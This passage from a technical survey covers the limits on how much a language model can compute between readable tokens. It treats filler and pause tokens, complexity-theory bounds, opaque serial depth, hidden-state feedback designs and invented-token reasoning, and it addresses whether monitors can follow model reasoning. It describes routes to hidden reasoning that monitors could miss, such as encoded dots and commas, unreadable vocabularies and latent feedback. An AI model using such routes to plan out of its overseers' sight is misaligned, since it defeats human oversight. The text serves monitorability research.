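A model could use fewer rounds by merging more than two shuffles at a time. An object that starts in a given place has 5⁴ = 625 possible routes through four shuffles. If the model checks all 625 at once, it can merge four shuffles in one round, and 1,024 shuffles take five rounds instead of ten. Merging eight at a time means checking 5⁸ = 390,625 routes for each starting place. Blank tokens could provide room for these checks, but the number of routes grows so fast that merging more shuffles at a time can save only a few rounds.

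There is good reason to think constant depth is too little for this problem, though no one has proved it. In 1986 Barrington proved that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of shuffles of five objects. A padded transformer that handled lists of every length could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. With four objects or fewer, TC0 circuits can handle lists of any length.

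Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on the five-object problem. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained another version that got the partial results as hints but couldn't write them down and read them back. Only the models with written steps did well on this problem. On addition modulo 7, which is inside TC0, shallow models with hints also did well on lists of reasonable length. None of the models had blank tokens, so the experiment doesn't compare writing with padding.

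Li and colleagues also use their theory to explain a 2022 experiment in which a model that output only dots did no better than one that answered immediately. The limit on depth can't be the whole explanation, because Brauer and colleagues later found that filler helps some large models.

### Does this rule out long hidden reasoning?

A forum post called *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* argues that people have read too much into Pfau and colleagues' results. Filler adds width but no layers, so the author counts the work on dots as evidence against the idea that language models can secretly do long-term reasoning.

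The shuffle problem supports this view only for lists of unlimited length, and only if TC0 ≠ NC1. A network can combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, halving the number left in each round. A task that looks to a person like a thousand dependent steps may therefore need only ten rounds. Even if every round takes two layers, a 60-layer network can do 30 rounds, which is enough for about a billion shuffles, more than any prompt contains. The model may not even need blank tokens, because the position of every second shuffle can hold the result for its pair, and later positions can merge those results.

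But this depends on a special property of shuffles: the model can group them in any way without changing the result, and two merged shuffles take no more space than one. Repeated squaring, another of the tasks that Li and colleagues tested, seems to have no such shortcut. Starting from 3 and keeping only the remainder after division by 77, the sequence runs 3, 9, 4, 16, 25. If the divisor is the product of two large secret primes, cryptographers know no way to get the result of 1,000 squarings that is much faster than doing them in turn. If each squaring takes at least one layer, a 60-layer network can do at most 60, with or without dots. A model that writes each result down can carry on for as long as it can write. (Li and colleagues used prime divisors below 1,000, which don't quite meet the conditions of the hardness assumption.)

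How much hidden reasoning 60 to 100 layers allow therefore depends on whether the reasoning is more like shuffling or squaring. Nobody has shown which one harmful planning resembles. Even the squaring case leaves a model some room for hidden reasoning, since sixty dependent steps is more than most people can do in their heads. The post's author concedes in a footnote that some frontier models have over 100 layers and could do a "non-trivial" amount of hidden sequential work.

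One reply to the post argues that filler could help with serial tasks even though it adds no layers. If a step normally takes more than three layers, but a model could do it in three by spreading the work over many positions, filler would free layers for later steps. The 625 routes are an example, since the extra width turns four dependent steps into one. Filler stops helping when even the shallowest method needs more layers than the network has.

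Another commenter tested questions such as "When was Obama's wife born?", where the model first has to identify the wife. Models were about equally bad at these with dots and with no reasoning, and much better when they could name the wife first. The commenter gives no figures. A plausible explanation is that a trained network looks up birth dates in earlier layers than spouses, so it finds the name too late to look up the date. A written name goes back in at the first layer and can then pass through the layers that look up birth dates.

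The usable depth of a trained network can therefore be well below its number of layers. In the shuffle problem, ten rounds of merging require ten sets of layers that have each learned to merge, and training may never produce all ten.

### Depth can return without text

Looping, where a model reruns the same block of layers within one forward pass, avoids both problems. A block that has learned to merge pairs of shuffles can run ten times to do all ten rounds, or 20 times for a million shuffles. Each run passes its full hidden states to the next without producing text.

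Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a padded model that runs its block about (log n)<sup>d</sup> times on an input of n tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>d</sup>. This class is defined like TC<sup>0</sup>, except that the depth of the circuits can grow as (log n)<sup>d</sup>. For an input of 1,024 tokens, the model would run its block about ten times when d is 1 and about 100 times when d is 2.

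Their proof starts from the path problem. Each run doubles the length of the known paths, so about log n runs are enough to solve it. Any other problem in NL translates into a path problem, and a padded transformer can do the translation in a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal then use the same method for a harder problem, evaluating a circuit of depth (log n)<sup>d</sup>, and every problem in TC<sup>d</sup> translates into that one.

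Across all values of d, these classes together make up NC, the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows as a power of log n. These problems include multiplying a long series of matrices and checking whether a sentence fits a grammar, neither of which is likely to be in TC0. Svete and colleagues extended the result to softmax attention. They also showed that constant-precision models reach the matching classes defined without threshold gates, and these classes also approach NC as d increases.

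A long chain of written tokens is still more powerful than this small number of loops unless NC = P, which most theorists doubt. But a model that looped a polynomial number of times could evaluate any polynomial-size circuit level by level, and so solve every problem in P without writing anything. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the number of loops small because they want a fast, parallel alternative to chain of thought, and a polynomial number of loops would have to run one after another, just as written tokens are generated one after another.

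The theorem applies only if the number of loops grows with the input. A model that always loops eight times has a larger fixed depth, and with padding it is still in TC0. But even a fixed number of loops weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text, because that argument depends on how many steps the model can take between one token and the next.

### When the model chooses its own filler

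A model can also get around the depth limit by writing tokens that look like filler but carry information. In Li and colleagues' construction, each written token records whether one gate's output is true or false, so two symbols are enough, such as "1" and "0" or a dot and a comma. In principle, a transformer that writes only dots and commas can therefore solve every problem in P.

For the shuffles, seven symbols, each a dot or a comma, can represent any of the 120 orders, because they have 128 possible combinations. After each shuffle, the model writes the new order as seven symbols and reads them back before the next shuffle. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes 7,168 symbols. Each symbol comes from a full forward pass that can use all the earlier symbols, so the chain of computation is thousands of times longer than a single pass.

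The serial work is possible because the model chooses the symbols. If it can write only dots and choose when to stop, up to 100 dots carry less than seven bits in total. If it can choose between a dot and a comma each time, 100 symbols carry up to 100 bits, and each symbol can pass on a new intermediate result. A longer chain is also much harder to replace with parallel work. A model could use blank tokens to try all 1,024 versions of a ten-symbol chain at once, but a chain of 100 symbols has 2<sup>100</sup> versions.

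In encoded use, the choice of symbols stores intermediate results, so the symbols are no longer blank. Replacing all the commas with dots would destroy those results, which true filler doesn't contain. The forum post makes an exception for this case, noting that steganography (hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text) is still possible in theory.

The theorems treat tokens as arbitrary symbols, so they apply equally to a chain of English sentences and a chain of punctuation. They support the claim that long serial reasoning in an ordinary transformer has to pass through its tokens, but they give no reason to expect that a person could read it. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable because of how models learn to use words, which further training could change.

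## How much real architectures can compute between readable tokens

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how much a model can compute between one written token and the next, and in a new design it may be unclear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person could read. Researchers can use it to estimate how much filler adds to a real model and which designs would let a model reason at length without writing.

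### Counting the steps

Here each wire in a circuit carries a number and each gate takes at most two inputs, whereas in complexity theory's circuits, wires carry bits and a threshold gate can take any number of them at once. A gate here can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller, or apply a function such as a square root to a single number. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two rounds, one to add the pairs and one to add the results.

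Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how this works on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Layer | Multiply | Add up | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
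| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All the multiplications in a layer happen at the same time, so they count as one step. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs no addition. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Nine is an upper bound, because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The formal definition uses the shallowest possible circuit, which is probably infeasible to find for a real network. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, including the network's own sequence of operations. The definition also limits the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of model parameters. Otherwise, a table listing the answer to every possible input could count as a shallow circuit.

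To find opaque serial depth, an analyst marks some points in the computation as readable and measures depth only along the paths between them. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning may do 1,000 forward passes in sequence, but its opaque serial depth is that of one pass, because each pass ends in a readable token.

No one knows yet whether harmful planning needs a long chain, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning in general. It shows that, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can find the best plan in every Markov decision process, a type of problem in which each action leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Planning in general therefore looks more like repeated squaring than like shuffling. But the result is about the hardest cases, so a plan to sabotage one particular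 test might be easy to find.

### What a longer row of dots adds

Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, has an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a context of T tokens. At the maximum context of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, so the bound is 11,662.

Ten of the 62 layers attend to the whole context. Each of these adds up T numbers twice, once to make the attention weights sum to one and once to combine the values, which gives the term 20 log₂ T. The other 52 layers attend to a window of fixed size, so each takes 185 steps however long the context is. Of those 185 steps, 91 come from seven sums over the 5,376 numbers in a hidden state, each of which takes 13 steps.

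Lengthening the context from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens adds 20 × log₂ 100, or about 133, steps to a pass of about 11,500 steps, an increase of roughly 1%. A hundred dots after a 1,000-token prompt add about three steps, before rounding. A hundred written tokens would allow a hundred more full passes in sequence.

The fixed windows keep Gemma's figure low. Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a transformer that attends to the whole context in every layer: L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with each logarithm rounded up, where L is the number of layers, d the size of the hidden state and S the context length. For 60 layers and hidden states of 7,168 numbers, the same lengthening adds about 9%. In both cases, filler adds a great deal of width but almost no depth, because the additional steps are more rounds of addition inside sums that the model does anyway and don't give it another layer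 in which to build on a result.

The totals depend heavily on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 4,490 steps by hand and 5,728 with a program that analyses the model's code. Redwood Research counts 1,954, mainly because it lets a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several operations can merge into one step. Comparisons between models are more informative than the totals, provided the same method produced both numbers.

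Even those comparisons can mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than models without experts. Their program gave a bound of 4,096 steps for one mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but the first model had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they evaluated it on a context of only 512 tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program on the Gemma 4 family and got the opposite order, with a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter model without experts.

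### Designs that send hidden states back

The differences between architectures can be far larger than these errors. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the hidden state and R the number of reasoning steps done without text.

| Design | What carries information without text | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Hidden states, moving only up through the layers | L(log T + log D) |
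| Recurrent blocks | A hidden state that each token updates in turn | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The last layer's output, fed back into the first layer | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent hidden memory | Stored activations that later queries read and rewrite | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Recurrent blocks can add one serial step per token, so 100,000 tokens could add 100,000 steps. But in some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, a parallel circuit can merge the updates in pairs and get the same result with extra depth that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. Redwood Research therefore rates Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer. It says the same of the DeltaNet layers in Kimi-K3, a large open model, although their overhead is greater.

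Coconut, a method from Meta, is the standard example of continuous latent reasoning. Instead of producing a token, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer. A thousand such steps are a thousand forward passes with no text in between. In a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B, that would be a chain of more than 11 million operations.

A model can also do this while it writes ordinary text. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the sampled token and combined it with the hidden state that produced it. The input to the next pass is W<sup>H</sup>h ⊙ σ(W<sup>G</sup>e), where h is the previous position's final hidden state and e is the embedding of the new token. σ turns each number in W<sup>G</sup>e into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each entry of W<sup>H</sup>h is passed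 on.

The combination adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens, and these matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one of the 400-billion-token models scored 68.1% with the feedback switched off and 70.7% with it on. A standard model trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%. Before instruction tuning, feedback often shortened the written reasoning. The effect was weaker after tuning, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to training examples that spell out every step.

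Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't increase the total depth of generation. With or without it, a model with L layers that writes T tokens can compute through a chain of about T × L layers. In a standard model that chain has to pass through every token, but in a full-bandwidth model it can run through the hidden states alone. Redwood Research therefore treats the full-bandwidth model's whole chain as opaque, even though the model also produces readable text.

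If a full-bandwidth model with 60 layers writes 100 dots, its hidden chain of computation can be about 6,000 layers long, the same length that an ordinary model gets by writing 100 readable tokens. Dots that an experimenter inserts would add much less depth, because the model reads them in one parallel pass without feedback. Each further pass with feedback would add only another 60 layers.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, let every layer read what the deeper layers produced at the previous token, because they had found that the final layer wasn't the best source of feedback. In a model with four billion parameters, average accuracy on 17 benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1.1% more computation per generated token. Their design beat the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes they tried. These models are much smaller than frontier models,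 but such gains from so little extra computation give developers a reason to try feedback on larger ones.

Looping usually increases depth by much less. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice and so works like a 44-layer model with shared weights. Xiong and colleagues describe Inkling 2 Mini, a Thinking Machines Lab model that runs its middle layers three times per token. In both models, the number of loops limits the added depth. Redwood Research warns of a variant without that limit, in which layers at different depths share one KV cache. Early loops at one token can then read what later loops stored at the previous token, so the chain of hidden computation grows with every token.

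### Twenty-eight times deeper, or hardly deeper at all

In DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, the amount of computation between readable tokens depends on what counts as readable. The model writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. It fills each block with random tokens, then revises them all together up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the current tokens and a vector for every position, which is an average of all token embeddings weighted by the probability the model gives each token. People can read the tokens directly, but the vectors need some decoding.

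Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, compared DiffusionGemma with the model it is based on, the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

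The largest figure applies only if DiffusionGemma runs all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues first removed everything from the vectors except information about tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on coding, maths and science benchmarks held up. They then examined those tokens using 800 prompts from real users. Even after the first revision, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at the same position or within ten positions of it, so the vectors mostly contained guesses about the final text.

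This supports the lower figure, but the evidence has gaps. "Resembled" could mean being among the 50 nearest tokens in the embedding space, which is a loose standard. Engels and colleagues also found that monitors could read DiffusionGemma's answers about as well as Gemma 4's, but those answers spanned many blocks, which the model writes in order as ordinary text. The test therefore can't measure how much reasoning a monitor would miss within a single block.

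In one case the finished text left out a step that the model had used. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number's last digit was 3. Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would have to see the earlier revisions to find the 3, so the figure of 1.1 applies only if somebody records them and decodes the vectors.

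### Counting only what began as human language

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether something is readable. One is to test whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to consider what training optimised it for, since a model trained to predict human text should tend to use words roughly as people do. In a November 2026 paper, Redwood Research turned the second idea into a rule people can apply before training starts.

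Under this rule, an output breaks the hidden chain only if it is rooted in natural language. The model must have learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images as well as prose. Developers must not have added outputs that had no meaning in that material, altered the model so that it treats its outputs as a different type of data, or trained it by passing gradients (the signals that adjust its weights) back through those outputs.

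The ban on new outputs excludes invented vocabularies. In a method called abstract chain of thought, a model reasons in extra tokens that correspond to no human language. Each is a discrete symbol that can carry about as little information as an English word, but that doesn't make it readable. Ordinary tokens are readable because pretraining tied them to human usage, while a new token takes on whatever meaning was useful during training. Under Redwood's rule, 500 of these tokens don't break the chain of hidden computation, so they multiply its depth by 500.

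Redwood considered a simpler rule that would limit only the number of bits passing through each break. This rule would be easier to state formally, but under it, abstract chain of thought would count as no deeper than reasoning in English.

The ban on repurposing outputs closes another loophole. A developer could otherwise train a system to translate its hidden states into long passages of text and then back into hidden states before the next pass. Every step would pass through words, but the words would only store vectors.

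The two groups disagree about models that feed a weighted blend of several possible tokens into the next pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call the blend readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed. Redwood Research would not, because the model never saw such blends in pretraining. Redwood counts the vectors in DiffusionGemma as opaque for the same reason. It calls attempts to decode these vectors worthwhile, but expects such methods to work less well as models grow.

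By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000 steps. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing at recent rates, depth would double every three to four years. Looping through all of a model's layers twice would therefore add as much depth as several years of ordinary scaling.

AI companies rarely publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't do the calculation for those models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish depth figures verified by outside evaluators. These would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies could give each figure as a multiple of an open model's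 depth, which would reveal little about the design and cancel out some differences in how depth is counted. OpenAI has already made a similar comparison, saying that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### What the number leaves out

Filler tokens mainly add width, which opaque serial depth barely measures. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens gives Gemma 3 27B a hundred times as many positions to compute at, but only 1% more depth. Width can sometimes replace depth, as when a model merges several shuffles at once. A group of AI agents that exchanged hidden states instead of text could also do a very large amount of unreadable work in parallel. For this reason, Redwood Research suggests also tracking the largest amount of computation that any connected system does without passing through text.

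The measure also doesn't reflect how training changes the text. A model's written reasoning might drift during reinforcement learning until nobody can follow it, but the model's depth under Redwood's rule would stay the same, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that anybody can understand what the model writes. Redwood chose this deliberately, because a rule that required legible text couldn't be applied before training and would tempt developers to train the reasoning to look clean, which could make it less honest.

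The steps also don't all matter equally. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation routine twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 steps. The routine works on only 16 numbers and has no trained parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Leaving it out of the count shortens the model's longest path by 25%. Redwood Research calls the inclusion of these steps a flaw in its definition.

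A trained model may use far less depth than the upper bound for its architecture. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They took four answers that a full-bandwidth model had written to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's stored keys and values without repeating its chain of hundreds of passes. Three parallel passes over the whole text recovered them to within about 1%, and the reconstruction led to the same top choice for the next token at 99.88% of positions.

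That model had learned mainly by predicting text, with at most three passes per example, so its training did little to encourage longer hidden chains. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers might encourage them. Wang and colleagues discuss how to do such training with hidden feedback, but they haven't tried it.

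## Experiments that train models to use empty tokens

The theorems about blank tokens do not show whether training can find the weights they describe. Since 2023, several groups have tested this by training models on rows of dots, adding a special pause token to the vocabulary, gradually deleting written reasoning, or replacing it with invented symbols. Some of these models learned to do a great deal of computation without words, but nearly all of those had first learned from text that spelled out the intermediate results.

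### Dots in place of working

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Pfau and colleagues. They trained a small Llama-style model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, from random weights on ten million examples of the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three tuples in a list sum to zero. Half of the examples had dots between the list and the answer, and the other half had a chain of thought there that gave the sum of every pair of tuples. They trained separate comparison models on only the lists and answers, for 25 passes through the data instead of five.

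Both kinds of model solved the problem on lists of six tuples with three digits each, but the comparison models fell further behind as the lists grew. At 12 tuples they scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random, while the model with dots still scored 100% on test examples that contained no written sums. The extra passes through the data make it unlikely that the comparison models just needed more training, and their success on short lists shows that they could learn the task.

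A model with 60 layers can do far more in one pass than a model with four, so it might need much longer lists before dots made any difference. Because the number of dots grows with the square of the list's length, Pfau and colleagues tried lengthening the tuples instead. Dots began to help at three digits per tuple in lists of ten tuples, and at six digits per tuple in lists of eight. The researchers still expect sums of whole numbers to be too simple to show a benefit in large models, and suggest that tasks in natural language might show one.

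The input format made the problem easier. The model received each tuple as a ready-made vector that encoded its digits and its place in the list, so it didn't have to assemble the tuple from separate characters. Pfau and colleagues estimate that ordinary digit-by-digit input would have required longer lists and two to four times the computation to show the same gap.

In their second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts how many pairs of tuples in a list sum to zero. One of ten keys shifts every digit in the list, and only the last token of the input identifies which one. Computation at each position can't use later tokens, so the computation at the tuples' positions can't use the key. The filler repeated the shifted list with dots in between, which put a copy of each tuple after the key. Unlike dots, these copies carry content, but they add nothing that the input didn't already contain.

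Accuracy was 93.6% with this filler, 95.1% with a chain of thought that wrote out the unshifted tuples, and 78.7% with neither. These are the best of five runs, because results varied a lot. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. The task resembles answering a question placed at the end of a long document, because the model is not given what to look for until the end of the input.

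### Why step-by-step examples did not transfer

The 3SUM model needed training examples with written sums to learn to use the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, with lists of 14 tuples, accuracy stayed at about 71% for all three random initializations, no better than answering immediately.

The kind of chain mattered too. In the successful runs, the chain for "A05 B75 C22 D13" began "AB 70 AC 27 AD 18" and went through the pairs in a fixed order. To write 70, the network has to add A and B, which it can read from the input without looking at any other sum. The written sums assign an addition to each position, and the network can still do that addition there when dots replace the sums.

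Pfau and colleagues then tried chains closer to the way a person would work. Given "A15 B75 C22 D13", such a chain starts with A, B and C, because their first digits sum to 0 modulo 10. Their second digits sum to 2, so the chain continues with B, C and D, where both sums are 0, which is a solution. In a different list, other groups would pass the first check, so the same position in the chain would hold something else. The computation needed at that position depends on earlier results, and a dot can't carry those results back to the network's first layer.

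After training on a mixture of these chains and dots, eight of nine models did no better with dots than models that answered immediately. The ninth model, which was given lists of ten, scored above 95% with dots. It still scored 93% with only a tenth of them, so it probably used a method that hardly relied on the dots.

Based on this, Pfau and colleagues would expect language models to start using filler only if natural language contains enough problems that can be split into parallel parts and the training text shows models how to split them.

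### Pauses from the start of training

Pauses can also help a model that has never seen such a demonstration, if its training includes them from the beginning. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. In some runs, they inserted pause tokens at random places, making up a tenth of each sequence. The model had to predict the words around the pauses but not the pauses themselves. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with either 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, and reported the better of the two results.

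With pauses in both stages, the larger model beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase to copy from a passage, and 8 on CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems rose from 7.5% to 8.5%, about 13 more correct answers out of 1,300.

When pauses were added only in fine-tuning, performance improved on about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and fell on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining gives a model a strong bias towards quick computation, which keeps it from making full use of a delay. A model trained with pauses in pretraining but given none afterwards clearly improved on only two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from computation at the pauses while answering, not from better training in general. Rows of full stops did not improve an ordinary model's performance.

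This success seems to conflict with the 3SUM result, since web text contains no neat lists of pairwise sums. The training signal may explain part of the difference. When a pause appears in running text, the model is trained to predict the words that follow, and its errors adjust what it computes at the pause. In the 3SUM runs with dots alone, the only feedback came from a single true-or-false answer.

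The tasks also differ. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra positions let a model spread its attention more finely over a passage, so that higher layers can combine the information from each position. That would help most with finding an answer in a text, the task with the largest gain. The gain was small on GSM8K, the task closest to multi-step reasoning.

On GSM8K, accuracy was highest with ten pause tokens, and with 50 it fell back to the level of a model with none. The smaller model improved on only six tasks, although Goyal and colleagues had thought that a small model might need the extra computation more. They guess that it has too few parameters to use that computation in varied ways. If so, pauses might help much larger models more, but they tested only two model sizes, which is too few to extrapolate from with much confidence.

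### Taking the words away

Another approach starts with a model that reasons in words, then removes the words. In an early version, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), one network learns to predict the hidden states of another that writes out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber found in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) that gradually deleting the steps works better. To multiply 12 by 34, their model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. Training then drops the first token of the working, then the second, and so on until the model goes straight from the question to the answer.

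| Model and task | Trained without steps | Steps deleted gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, and its written working for a 9-digit multiplication took 246 tokens. No filler tokens replaced the working, so the model had to do most of the computation over the 19 tokens of the question. It could do some while writing the answer, which has up to 18 digits. The model writes these one at a time, lowest first, and each digit gets a new forward pass that can read the ones before it. Multiplication also suits the method because the partial products don't depend on one another.

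Results were weaker on word problems. Mistral 7B recovered 13 of the 30 points that written steps added, and Phi-3 recovered only 3 of 46.

Deleting the working from the end instead of the beginning was much less successful. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so if they are deleted first, the model has only the few positions between the end of the remaining working and the answer to compute them.

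The training is also fragile. In the 7-digit task, removing eight tokens per pass through the data worked, but removing 16 did not. Two runs on 9-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, yet one solved the task and the other failed. On 11-digit numbers, the model never learned to work without any written steps, but a version that kept some of them got more than 70% right at four times the speed.

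In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that a related procedure, which replaces the deleted steps with blanks, works on a parity problem. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer is the parity of a secret subset that the model has to discover from examples. If the only feedback is the final answer and the number of examples and updates is polynomial, no method that relies on slightly noisy gradients can do meaningfully better than guessing.

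Suppose the secret subset is bits 2, 3, 5 and 8, each written as 1 or −1, so that the parity is their product. The full chain of thought has three entries: the product of bits 2 and 3, the product of bits 5 and 8, and the product of those two results, which is the answer. In the first stage, the chain is visible, and the model's first layer learns to compute the first two entries from the input. In the second stage, zeros replace those two entries. The first layer still computes their values in the hidden states at the same positions, so the second layer can learn to multiply them.

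Learning a subset of k bits takes log₂ k stages, each of which trains one new layer. The new layer starts with its attention spread evenly. The gradient is largest at the two correct positions, so one large step, followed by rounding the weights to whole numbers, concentrates the attention there. The rounding also keeps later stages from disturbing layers that are already trained. Each stage needs slightly more than n² examples.

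Huang and colleagues also ran the procedure on 30-bit strings with a secret subset of 16 bits. Their four-layer model's error jumped each time zeros replaced another level of the chain, then fell back. The model finished at 100% accuracy.

The proof shows how an empty token can take over the computation of a written step, but Huang and colleagues built much of the solution into the network. Fixed switches determine which positions each layer fills in, a mask limits what those positions can attend to, and training adjusts only the attention weights. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that gradual removal can work without this built-in structure. But written reasoning rarely forms a neat tree, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that applying their schedule to a language model would require a heuristic for dividing the reasoning into stages.

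### An invented vocabulary

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, developed abstract chain of thought, in which a model writes its chain of thought in tokens that don't belong to any human language. They added 64 new tokens with no meaning to the vocabularies of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained the models to write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before answering.

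The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model needs a warm-up to learn to use them. In the first step of the warm-up, each example contains a question, a written chain of thought, a string of new tokens and the answer, in that order. The new tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but a mask prevents the answer from doing so. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer only through the hidden states at the new tokens. The strings of new tokens are random at first.

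The second step removes the written reasoning, so the model generates a string from the question alone. Training teaches it both to produce such strings and to follow them with the right answer. After three rounds of these two steps, the model goes through reinforcement learning. Another model scores its responses, and training makes the strings that led to high-scoring responses more likely.

The results for Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, were as follows. The token counts include the answer as well as the reasoning.

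| Test | Written reasoning | Tokens | Abstract chain of thought | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME'25 (harder competition maths) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the output shrank by a factor of 11.6 and the score fell by 1.8 points. On AIME'25, the output shrank by a factor of only 2.7, to 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of those could be invented tokens, so more than 3,300 must have been ordinary text. On the hardest problems, the model presumably still reasoned in words, in the answer it wrote after the invented tokens.

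Both training stages were necessary. Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% on MATH-500 before either stage, 82.0% after reinforcement learning without a warm-up, and 88.0% after the warm-up alone.

The order of the invented tokens matters, so the method relies on encoded use rather than on filler. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, even though the number of positions stayed the same. Some of that loss may come from giving the model strings unlike any it had seen in training. But shuffling lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points before reinforcement learning, compared with 7.8 points after it, which suggests that reinforcement learning put more information into the order.

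Ramji and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models with pause tokens, and all of them scored lower than before on MATH-500, HotpotQA and a test of instruction-following. However, the original Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,205 tokens per problem on MATH-500, while the version with pauses produced 142. Late-added pauses were therefore a poor substitute for written reasoning, but it is still unclear whether they are better than having neither. Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion did much better in the same comparison, scoring 88.6% with 169 tokens, but it took 22 rounds of training.

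### Training Qwen3-235B on filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to use filler, which helps it only in some settings. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on sequences that Claude Opus 4.5, which gains more from filler, supplied for arithmetic problems. The filler was either a count from 1 to 100 or a row of dots. Some runs trained Qwen to reproduce both the filler and the answer, and others only the answer. Some runs used every problem, and others only those that Opus 4.5 had solved.

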